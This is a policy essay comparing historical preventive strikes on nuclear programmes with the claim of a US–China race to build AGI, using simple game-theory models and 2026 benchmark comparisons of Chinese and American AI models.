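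North Korea drew the opposite lesson from the invasion of Iraq. In April 2003 its government said Iraq's fate showed the need for a powerful deterrent, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006. The war did not start North Korea's nuclear programme, because it had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before the invasion. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his weapons, and North Korean officials publicly called his bargain a trick to disarm him.

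## 1963 to 2026: attacks on nuclear programmes, considered and carried out

American officials debated an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 and decided against it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they attacked Iran again and started a much longer war. These attacks were preventive, because none of the countries attacked had a bomb yet.

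| | China, 1963–64 | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Right that a bomb was coming, wrong about key plants | Right about the reactor, unclear about plans for a bomb | Right about the reactor | Detailed until June 2025, poor since |
| Fear | A nuclear China would be more aggressive | A bomb for Saddam Hussein | A secret source of plutonium | A bomb soon after a decision to build one |
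| Action | None | One air strike | One air strike | A 12-day air campaign, then a war |
| Delay | None | Disputed | Apparently permanent | Unknown; no confirmed enrichment since June 2025 |
| Response | Tested a bomb in October 1964 | Began a secret weapons programme | Denied everything and did not retaliate | Shut out inspectors, fired missiles, closed the Strait of Hormuz |

### China, 1963 to 1964

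President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China might become the most dangerous situation the United States had faced since the Second World War. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the responses the US government considered, including bombing and covert paramilitary raids. American officials also discussed military action with Taiwan.

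In July 1963 Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev was not interested. That September Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 commandos to the nuclear plant at Baotou, in northern China.

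American analysts thought Baotou had a reactor for making plutonium, but the site was a fuel plant. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts did not think was producing yet. In August 1964 the intelligence agencies judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October. A raid on Baotou could have started a war and would probably have done little to delay the test.

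Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main case for restraint. His study of October 1963 argued that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. He expected the United States to keep facing the same problems in Asia, such as low-level border wars and revolutionary movements with Chinese support. In a later paper on a possible attack on China's nuclear plants, he warned that the United States could not be sure of finding them all, and that even a successful strike might gain only four or five years.

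The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, received the study well, but the article's title overstates the study's influence. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked attack but kept the option of striking China's nuclear plants if war broke out for some other reason. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action. The Soviet ambassador answered that he took a Chinese bomb for granted.

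Robert Johnson's predictions held up well. China fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it did not become bolder in the way Kennedy had feared. It promised on the day of its first test never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept only about twenty missiles that could reach most of the United States. In 1969 the Soviets were themselves considering an attack on China, and one of their diplomats asked an American official how Washington would react. President Nixon visited Beijing three years later.

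The Chinese bomb still had serious consequences. It gave India a reason to build its own, China later helped Pakistan with its bomb, and by 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 600 Chinese warheads. But a delay of four or five years would have prevented almost none of that.

### Iraq, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and said it was for research. Israel believed it was for a bomb, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed it. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could cause a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously.

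Many people later saw the raid as a model. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, gave the Israeli air force commander who had overseen it a satellite photograph of the ruins, with a note thanking him for making the Gulf War easier. But inspectors found a secret nuclear programme after the war, which disproves the common claim, quoted in Duck of Minerva, that the raid ended Saddam's nuclear ambitions forever.

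*The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (Hot Air, 2012) summarises the work of the political scientist Dan Reiter, who doubts that the reactor was an urgent threat. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited regularly. Even if Iraq had evaded them, Reiter thinks it would have needed several years, perhaps until well into the 1990s, to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Iraq had not begun to design the bomb itself.

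In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to study the raid's effects. She found that it triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed and pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, which was harder and slower than making plutonium in a reactor. The programme was badly inefficient, but within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb.

A defender of the raid can argue that Saddam might have decided to build a bomb anyway, and that he could have expelled the French and the inspectors once he had a working reactor. If so, closing the easier route was valuable. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a decision that Saddam had not clearly made in 1981, whereas his decision to seek a bomb after the raid is well documented. Even without the raid, on Reiter's timetable, Iraq would probably not have had a bomb from Osirak by 1991, so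 it is hard to credit the raid with Iraq's lack of one in the Gulf War.

The raid also made Iraq harder to monitor. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security. Iraq began a secret programme after this raid, and American agencies still had not detected it in 1990. The bombs also did not destroy the reactor's fuel, which contained weapons-grade uranium. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash effort to make a bomb from that fuel and other fuel supplied by the Soviet Union, but the Gulf War interrupted it.

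### Syria, 2007

In March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. They showed a nearly finished reactor of the type North Korea used to make plutonium for its bombs. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but had not worked out what it was, so the threat was nearly missed.

Once the CIA had the photographs, it had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium or any work on a warhead. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Four years after the invasion of Iraq, he was asking for much more evidence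 than he had required in 2002.

Israel had less doubt about the reactor's purpose. The reactor had no power lines, and it was too remote and secret to be much use for research. Its estimated power was about 25 megawatts. At the same rate per megawatt as the Manhattan Project's heavy-water reactor, it would have made about 19 grams of plutonium a day, enough for a bomb in roughly 11 months. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on the night of 5 to 6 September 2007, before it had started up.

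Israel said nothing about the strike for more than ten years. Its officials thought President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. Assad said Israel had hit an unused military building, then had the site bulldozed. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to replace the reactor Israel destroyed. Islamic State took the area in 2014 and might have captured a working reactor if the strike had not happened. Of the three programmes attacked, this is the only one where the strike clearly worked. Israel had photographs of the inside, and the target was a single building that Syria could not rebuild without foreign help.

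### What the United States knew about Iran in 2025

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Jewish Insider reports that she also said Iran's taboo on discussing nuclear weapons in public was eroding, and that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without a bomb. According to Tollast (2025), *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*, the agencies' written assessment added that pressure on Khamenei to change his mind had probably grown.

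By 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, but enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach that level. Making the roughly 25 kilograms needed for a bomb would take about 44 kilograms of Iran's stock. By a rough calculation, a single group of 174 of Iran's better centrifuges could do this in a little over three weeks. Iran would then still have had to build the weapon.

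Iran was close to having the material for a bomb, but American intelligence agencies judged that it had not decided to make one. Israel said that Iran had begun to move towards a weapon. On 17 June, when a reporter reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said," and added that Iran had been very close to having a bomb.

There was a serious argument for acting on Iran's capability. No other country without nuclear weapons had enriched uranium to 60%, and on 12 June the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. If Iran had decided to build a bomb, other countries might have found out only after it had moved the uranium to a small hidden plant. But the same facts were also a reason to keep inspectors near the uranium, and an attack put their access at risk.

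### What the attacks on Iran damaged

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting stopped after 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 19 November 2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, but the Pentagon said in July 2025 that the delay was one to two years.

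Neither estimate settled what had happened to the uranium. It was in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (7 August 2026) cites an independent estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60% might still be buried there. The rest was thought to be at Fordow and Natanz. American intelligence reportedly believed Iranians could still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

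The attacks also ended most inspections. The IAEA had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. It withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. The two sides agreed in September on how inspectors could return, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November.

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Tehran and other cities. On 18 March Gabbard told the Senate in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes (Hall and Schneid, 2026). In her spoken testimony she instead said that Iran was trying to recover from the damage. Defense One (2026) noted that the written version contradicted the administration's justification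 for the war.

By the end of March the new attacks had damaged the entrances to one of the Natanz plants and severely damaged a heavy water plant at Khondab. Something also hit a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr. The new attacks did much less damage to the nuclear programme than the 2025 strikes, because most of the important plants were already out of action.

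In the wider war, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage that carries much of the world's oil. A ceasefire began on 8 April but did not hold well. The IAEA (2026) reports that on 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the plant to use diesel generators. In early June Iranian drones killed one person at Kuwait's main airport.

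### Where matters stood in late 2026

On 18 June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently lifting them. American strikes were continuing in July, when US intelligence judged them unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The two countries missed the 17 August deadline for a full agreement.

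In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors could still visit the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, but they could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said on 13 November that it did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether it held nuclear material. Some of these gaps predate the bombing, because inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021.

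On 4 November Trump said he would attack Iran again because it was "the only answer" in the long term. The same day Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports both remarks. On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). In an interview published on 6 December, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was ready for either talks or another war (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

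Nobody has shown that Iran has resumed enrichment or decided to build a bomb. But Ali Khamenei's refusal to authorise one was central to the American judgement of March 2025, and his son Mojtaba has since replaced him as supreme leader. That judgement is little help in predicting what Mojtaba will do.

### When an attack buys time

The effect of an attack on the risk of a bomb can be split in two:

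chance of a bomb = chance that the rival decides to build one × chance that it then succeeds.

Bombing lowers the second number but may raise the first. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of deciding to build a bomb and, if it does, an 80% chance of succeeding within ten years. The overall risk is 24%. An attack that halves its chance of success but raises the chance that it decides to try to 70% leaves the risk at 28%, slightly worse than before. If the government had already decided, the same attack would have cut the risk from 80% to 40%. (The numbers are invented.)

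This helps to explain why the strike on Syria worked better than the one on Iraq. Syria had already secretly built a reactor that was good for little except making plutonium, so a strike was less likely to provoke a decision to build a bomb. In Iraq the raid seems to have prompted that decision. In 2025 American intelligence judged that Iran, like Iraq before the raid, had not decided to build a bomb. Unfortunately, intelligence agencies usually know least about a rival's decisions, as the missile gap and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons both showed.

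How far an attack sets back a nuclear programme also depends on the target. Reactors are large and slow to build, and Iraq and Syria got theirs from abroad. The heavy water plant that Norwegian saboteurs attacked in 1943 was also large and slow to build. Enriched uranium and centrifuges are easier to move and hide, and bombing does not remove what a country's engineers know. Anyone proposing to attack data centres would have to consider what could be copied or moved before the attack.

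Whether a strike leads to a war depends largely on the target's ability to retaliate and what it thinks the attacker wants. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and could not easily open a second war. Assad could do nothing without admitting weakness. Iran could hit American bases and block oil shipments, and its leaders had more reason to do so because the 2026 attacks went far beyond nuclear sites.

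The value of a delay also depends on what governments do with it. In Iraq, the raid did not end the nuclear programme, but inspectors with strong powers did after 1991. The attacks on Iran have so far gained about 18 months, during which inspectors lost track of the uranium and two rounds of talks failed. If an agreement eventually accounts for the uranium, the attacks will look better than they do now.

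Four cases cannot show how often preventive attacks succeed. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that such attacks are relatively rare. Islamic State, the Gulf War and Syria's civil war all affected the outcomes, and the outcome in Iran is still unknown. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so the results may not apply to harder targets. The comparison leaves out programmes that ended without an attack. The United States pressed its dependent allies South Korea and Taiwan into giving up theirs, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

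## 2018 to 2026: the claim that China is racing to build AGI

China's government has said since 2017 that it wants the country to lead the world in AI. American officials and commentators increasingly describe this as a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a different and more alarming goal for which there is much less evidence. Several Chinese companies say they want AGI, and Beijing occasionally mentions it, but China's national plans are mostly about using AI in the economy.

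### From leading in AI to building AGI

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government has backed it with significant subsidies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. Also in 2017, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the story, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the claim, retells it.

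In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its *Final Report* of 2021 said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas. They cited China's declared ambition, resources and progress. This was good evidence for their claims, which were about AI throughout the economy and the armed forces, not AGI. They also warned that AI was widening a "window of vulnerability", a phrase politicians had used around 1980 for a Soviet threat to American missiles that never materialised.

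AGI became central after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, leading figures in the Biden administration came to think that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that it would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a country could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Anyone who accepted this theory had reason to fear a Chinese AGI project, whether or not one existed.

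Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in Situational Awareness, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, would decide the military balance and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He wrote that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and predicted that the Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI. These claims may be right, but they concern what China could do and what it might decide later, and are not evidence that it was already racing to build AGI.

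That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Its findings about China were more measured than this recommendation. The report described China as developing AI for economic growth and for military uses such as autonomous vehicles, with "mixed success". It also put the United States ahead in advanced chips, AI models and total compute (the computing power used to train and run those models).

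One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely reports that the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends that the United States build it. Lovely asks why solid evidence, if there was any, didn't make it into the report, but he doesn't claim to know that China isn't racing. The commissioners had received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they could publish.

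Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, has been more open about his reasoning. He told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. In May 2025 he said of China's AI developers, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). That assumption is a sensible precaution when planning cyber defences, but it can't be disproved as an estimate of what China has, because a weak Chinese model would only suggest that China was hiding a better one.

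The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed the definition of winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In January 2026 a Pentagon memo on AI strategy referred in passing to "the AI arms race". Singh (2026) observes in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memo treats the race as a settled fact. By September President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" None of these statements offers evidence that Beijing is trying to build AGI, and some of the officials do not think the race is about AGI.

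### What Beijing and Chinese companies are pursuing

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries, mainly to raise growth and cope with demographic change. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer also finds no concerted government effort to centralise compute, which a state AGI programme of the kind Americans imagine would need.

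The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is a sign of cautious official interest. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which can simply mean AI with many uses.

Companies are bolder, and the heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. They have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks that true AGI will have to interact with the physical world. He is evidently seeking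 AGI, but a programme based on his ideas might be very different from an American one.

Low spending is ambiguous evidence, because American export controls have kept many advanced chips out of China. A company that wanted to race but couldn't get the chips would also concentrate on efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis on other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and Chinese government policy. The United States has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and how Chinese companies use them may be better evidence than their earlier behavior.

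Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would have a strong reason to stop these releases, since they help its rivals. It might still let companies publish their second-best models. A security executive told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, and that the gap with the United States could therefore be smaller or larger than it looks.

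Even some hawks agree that China's main effort is not to build AGI. The Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), which the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies republished, argues that China is trying to spread its technology cheaply so that the world comes to depend on it, rather than competing to develop the best AI. This may well threaten American interests, but a crash programme to build AGI first is a poor response.

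### How strong is each reading?

The strongest argument that China is not racing combines evidence from its plans, spending and openness with a plausible motive for waiting. The physicist Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing and found no interest in an AI arms race, according to a reply by the essayist Gwern Branwen that Lovely reprints. Hsu found people quietly confident that if the Americans built something important, China could copy it a few years later and make it more cheaply. This account is second-hand and dates from 2024, but it fits the official documents and gives a reason why a capable and ambitious country might choose not to race.

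The strongest argument on the other side is that this could change quickly. China has capable companies whose leaders say they want AGI, and a government that can direct them, so it would not need to build a programme from nothing. It would also have strong reasons to keep one secret. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme inside ostensibly civilian institutes, and expanded it soon after the CIA had judged the Soviet military sceptical of such weapons. A government that waits for proof of a Chinese AGI project might get it too late to respond.

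On the public evidence, the first reading better describes what Beijing has been doing, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting what Beijing will do if AI starts to look militarily decisive. The second reading supports preparing for a Chinese race, watching for signs of one and protecting American laboratories from theft. It doesn't establish that the race has begun, though its supporters often write as if it did.

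### The missile-gap comparison

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States paces its AI development misread Beijing's capabilities. Lovely made the same comparison in 2024, after OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned of a "compute gap". In both cases, people inferred a rival's aims from what it could build. AI companies that want contracts or lighter regulation also stand to gain from the alarm, as the Air Force did during the missile gap.

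The comparison is weaker on capability, because most of the forecast Soviet missiles did not exist, while Chinese AI models exist and anyone can test the public ones. By most estimates, Chinese models are months behind the American frontier. The doubt about the present claim concerns China's intentions.

After the missile gap, analysts in the 1960s forecast too few Soviet missiles because they assumed that Moscow wanted only a satisfactory deterrent. That mistake should worry sceptics of the claim that China is racing to build AGI. Their view that China only wants to spread AI through its economy is a similar assumption about a rival's limited aims. It is better documented than the assumption about Moscow was, but the documents can be out of date.

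In his Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, Marc Thiessen (2026) raises a different objection. He points out that the United States could have closed a missile gap by building missiles faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks a country that falls behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI helps to build still better AI. If Brose is right, dismissing a real race would be far more harmful now than in 1960.

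But nobody knows whether it is right. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no clear finish line and that rivals will copy each advance. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and estimates that China narrowed the gap in AI models even while Washington was tightening export controls. The follower has been able to catch up so far, but mostly in a period when people did nearly all the research, and that experience may be a poor guide once AI does much of it. Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, thinks that whether AI is a race at all depends partly on whether it will be a "super weapon" that eclipses nuclear arms. He suggests that coming second or third to the bomb may not have mattered very much in the Cold War.

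### Dangers that do not depend on a race

Some warnings about Chinese AI would hold even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes this case in its Red Lines report, which CNAS (2026) summarises as finding a serious and growing threat to national security. The report treats what models from seven Chinese developers can do now, such as help with cyberattacks, as more important than how far behind they are. A speaker at Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* made a similar point about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. The speaker argued that even if the United States keeps a lead of six to nine months, the follower eventually reaches the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

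This argument is good but easy to misuse. If a model is dangerous once it can help design a weapon, a longer American lead only postpones the day when a Chinese model can do the same. The United States could use the extra months to patch software and strengthen its defences, but that would take work beyond racing ahead.

In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. Whether those measures are worthwhile depends on how secure the models are and how hard they would be to replace, and hardly at all on whether anyone in Beijing is trying to build AGI.

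### When beliefs about a rival decide policy

How much the race claim matters depends on what each country stands to gain by racing. Suppose two countries can each either race or show restraint, and the outcomes have these invented values for the first country:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game. Each country does best if both hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, restraint is worth 4(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Restraint is better as long as *q* is below one third, so an estimate of the rival's intentions can be enough to decide whether to race.

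If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, evidence about Chinese intentions makes no difference to the decision. Someone who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world, and that building it fast is fairly safe, should want to race even against a rival who is certain to hold back. Such a person doesn't need the claim that China is racing to reach that conclusion, but can use it to persuade others.

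In the assurance game, a worst-case doctrine leaves a government no choice but to race, even when restraint has the higher expected payoff. If there is a 1% chance that the rival is racing, the expected payoff is 3.96 for restraint and 2.99 for racing. A government that followed Dick Cheney's rule, or Kuiken's advice to always assume that China is doing better than it seems, would treat the 1% chance as a certainty and race.

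The hawks' best reply is that the table understates how bad losing would be. If holding back alone means permanent domination by a rival, that outcome might be worth −20 instead of 0. Restraint is then better only if the chance that China is racing is below about 4%, and nobody can be that sure it isn't.

Researchers at RAND have built a more general version. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a value of *A* to the country that builds AGI first and *B* to the other. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse, war or loss of control. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

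(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If it is smaller than *c*, the countries are in a coordination game like the one in the table, where mutual restraint is stable once they reach it. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2. If *c* = 1, both countries race. If *c* = 3, restraint is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below 1 − 2/3, which is again one third. If *c* = 10, that threshold rises to 80%.

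The argument about China is partly about how dangerous fast AI development is. The model assumes that both countries agree on the danger. If Beijing rated the danger at 1 and Washington rated it at 10, Beijing would race, and Washington's best response in the model would be to race as well. Persuading the other side that the danger is real can therefore matter as much as finding out what it is doing.

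In the model, one racer is also as dangerous as two, which favours joining in once the other has started. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. In the example with a cost of 3, suppose a second racer doubles it to 6. A country facing a racing rival would then get 0 by racing and 1 by holding back, so holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

When Abraham and colleagues repeat the game over many rounds, they find that cooperation is easier if ordinary AI development brings high returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. But each country has to be able to check what the other is doing. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic. He finds that in a single round the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, though cooperation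 would bring the most growth. Powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

### What a mistaken race could cost

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing, at least publicly. They note that there is less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race, and that a country in a desperate contest would hardly sell chips to its rival, as the United States does to China. They think starting a race would create three dangers.

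The first risk is that the United States loses the race. An American crash programme could push China into starting its own, and China might win a contest it would otherwise not have entered. Spies might also erase any lead soon after a country gained it.

The second risk is war. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles a country has, so each side might enter a crisis believing it was stronger. A race could also encourage governments to automate military decisions, and it would add to the tension over Taiwan, whose factories make much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but they think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself and the other side expects to end up at its rival's mercy.

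The third danger is losing control of the AI. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, takes time, and a race would leave less of it. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. Unlike the other two dangers, this one doesn't depend on who wins. In the table where losing alone was worth −20, if the expected harm from loss of control lowers the value of any race, by either side, by 10 for both, then how likely a Chinese race must be to justify joining one goes back up from 4% to one third.

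Aschenbrenner used the same danger as an argument for racing. A "healthy lead", he wrote, would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of that lead to work on safety. This is the best answer to the charge that racing is reckless, because a country that is barely ahead would risk losing its lead if it paused. But the United States would have to build a large lead without provoking an attack, recognise the moment to slow down, and then do so. Rendall and colleagues particularly doubt that it would slow down, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Branwen asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two while other countries rushed to catch up. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked the same question once they knew that Germany had no serious bomb programme.

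A race started on a mistaken belief may also be hard to call off, because it can make the belief come true. In the first table, a country that races against a restrained rival gets 3 instead of 4. The rival then gets 0, so it does better by racing too, and both end up with 2. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer a story that gives a hint of how this might happen. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

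## How well a rival's AI capability can be measured in 2026

Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese AI models two to nine months behind the best American ones. Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. The published tests cover only models that Chinese companies have released.

A missile launcher was a good unit to count because it stayed in one place and held one missile. The nearest equivalent in AI is a chip running a model, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. But a chip's value depends on the model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy, and the same chip can also be used for other work, such as weather forecasting. A full measure of AI power would have to cover the quality of the models, the number of copies running and how companies and armed forces use them, but most published estimates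 cover only quality.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek published itself, it looked about two months behind.

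Both figures could have been reported honestly, because how DeepSeek V4 compares with American models depends on the test. It beat Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and roughly matched it in science. It did much worse at hacking challenges (32% against 46%), translating programs between computer languages (44% against 60%) and abstract puzzles (46% against 63%). CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results. Two of the nine were not public, which makes it harder for a model to score well because its training data included the questions.

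To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

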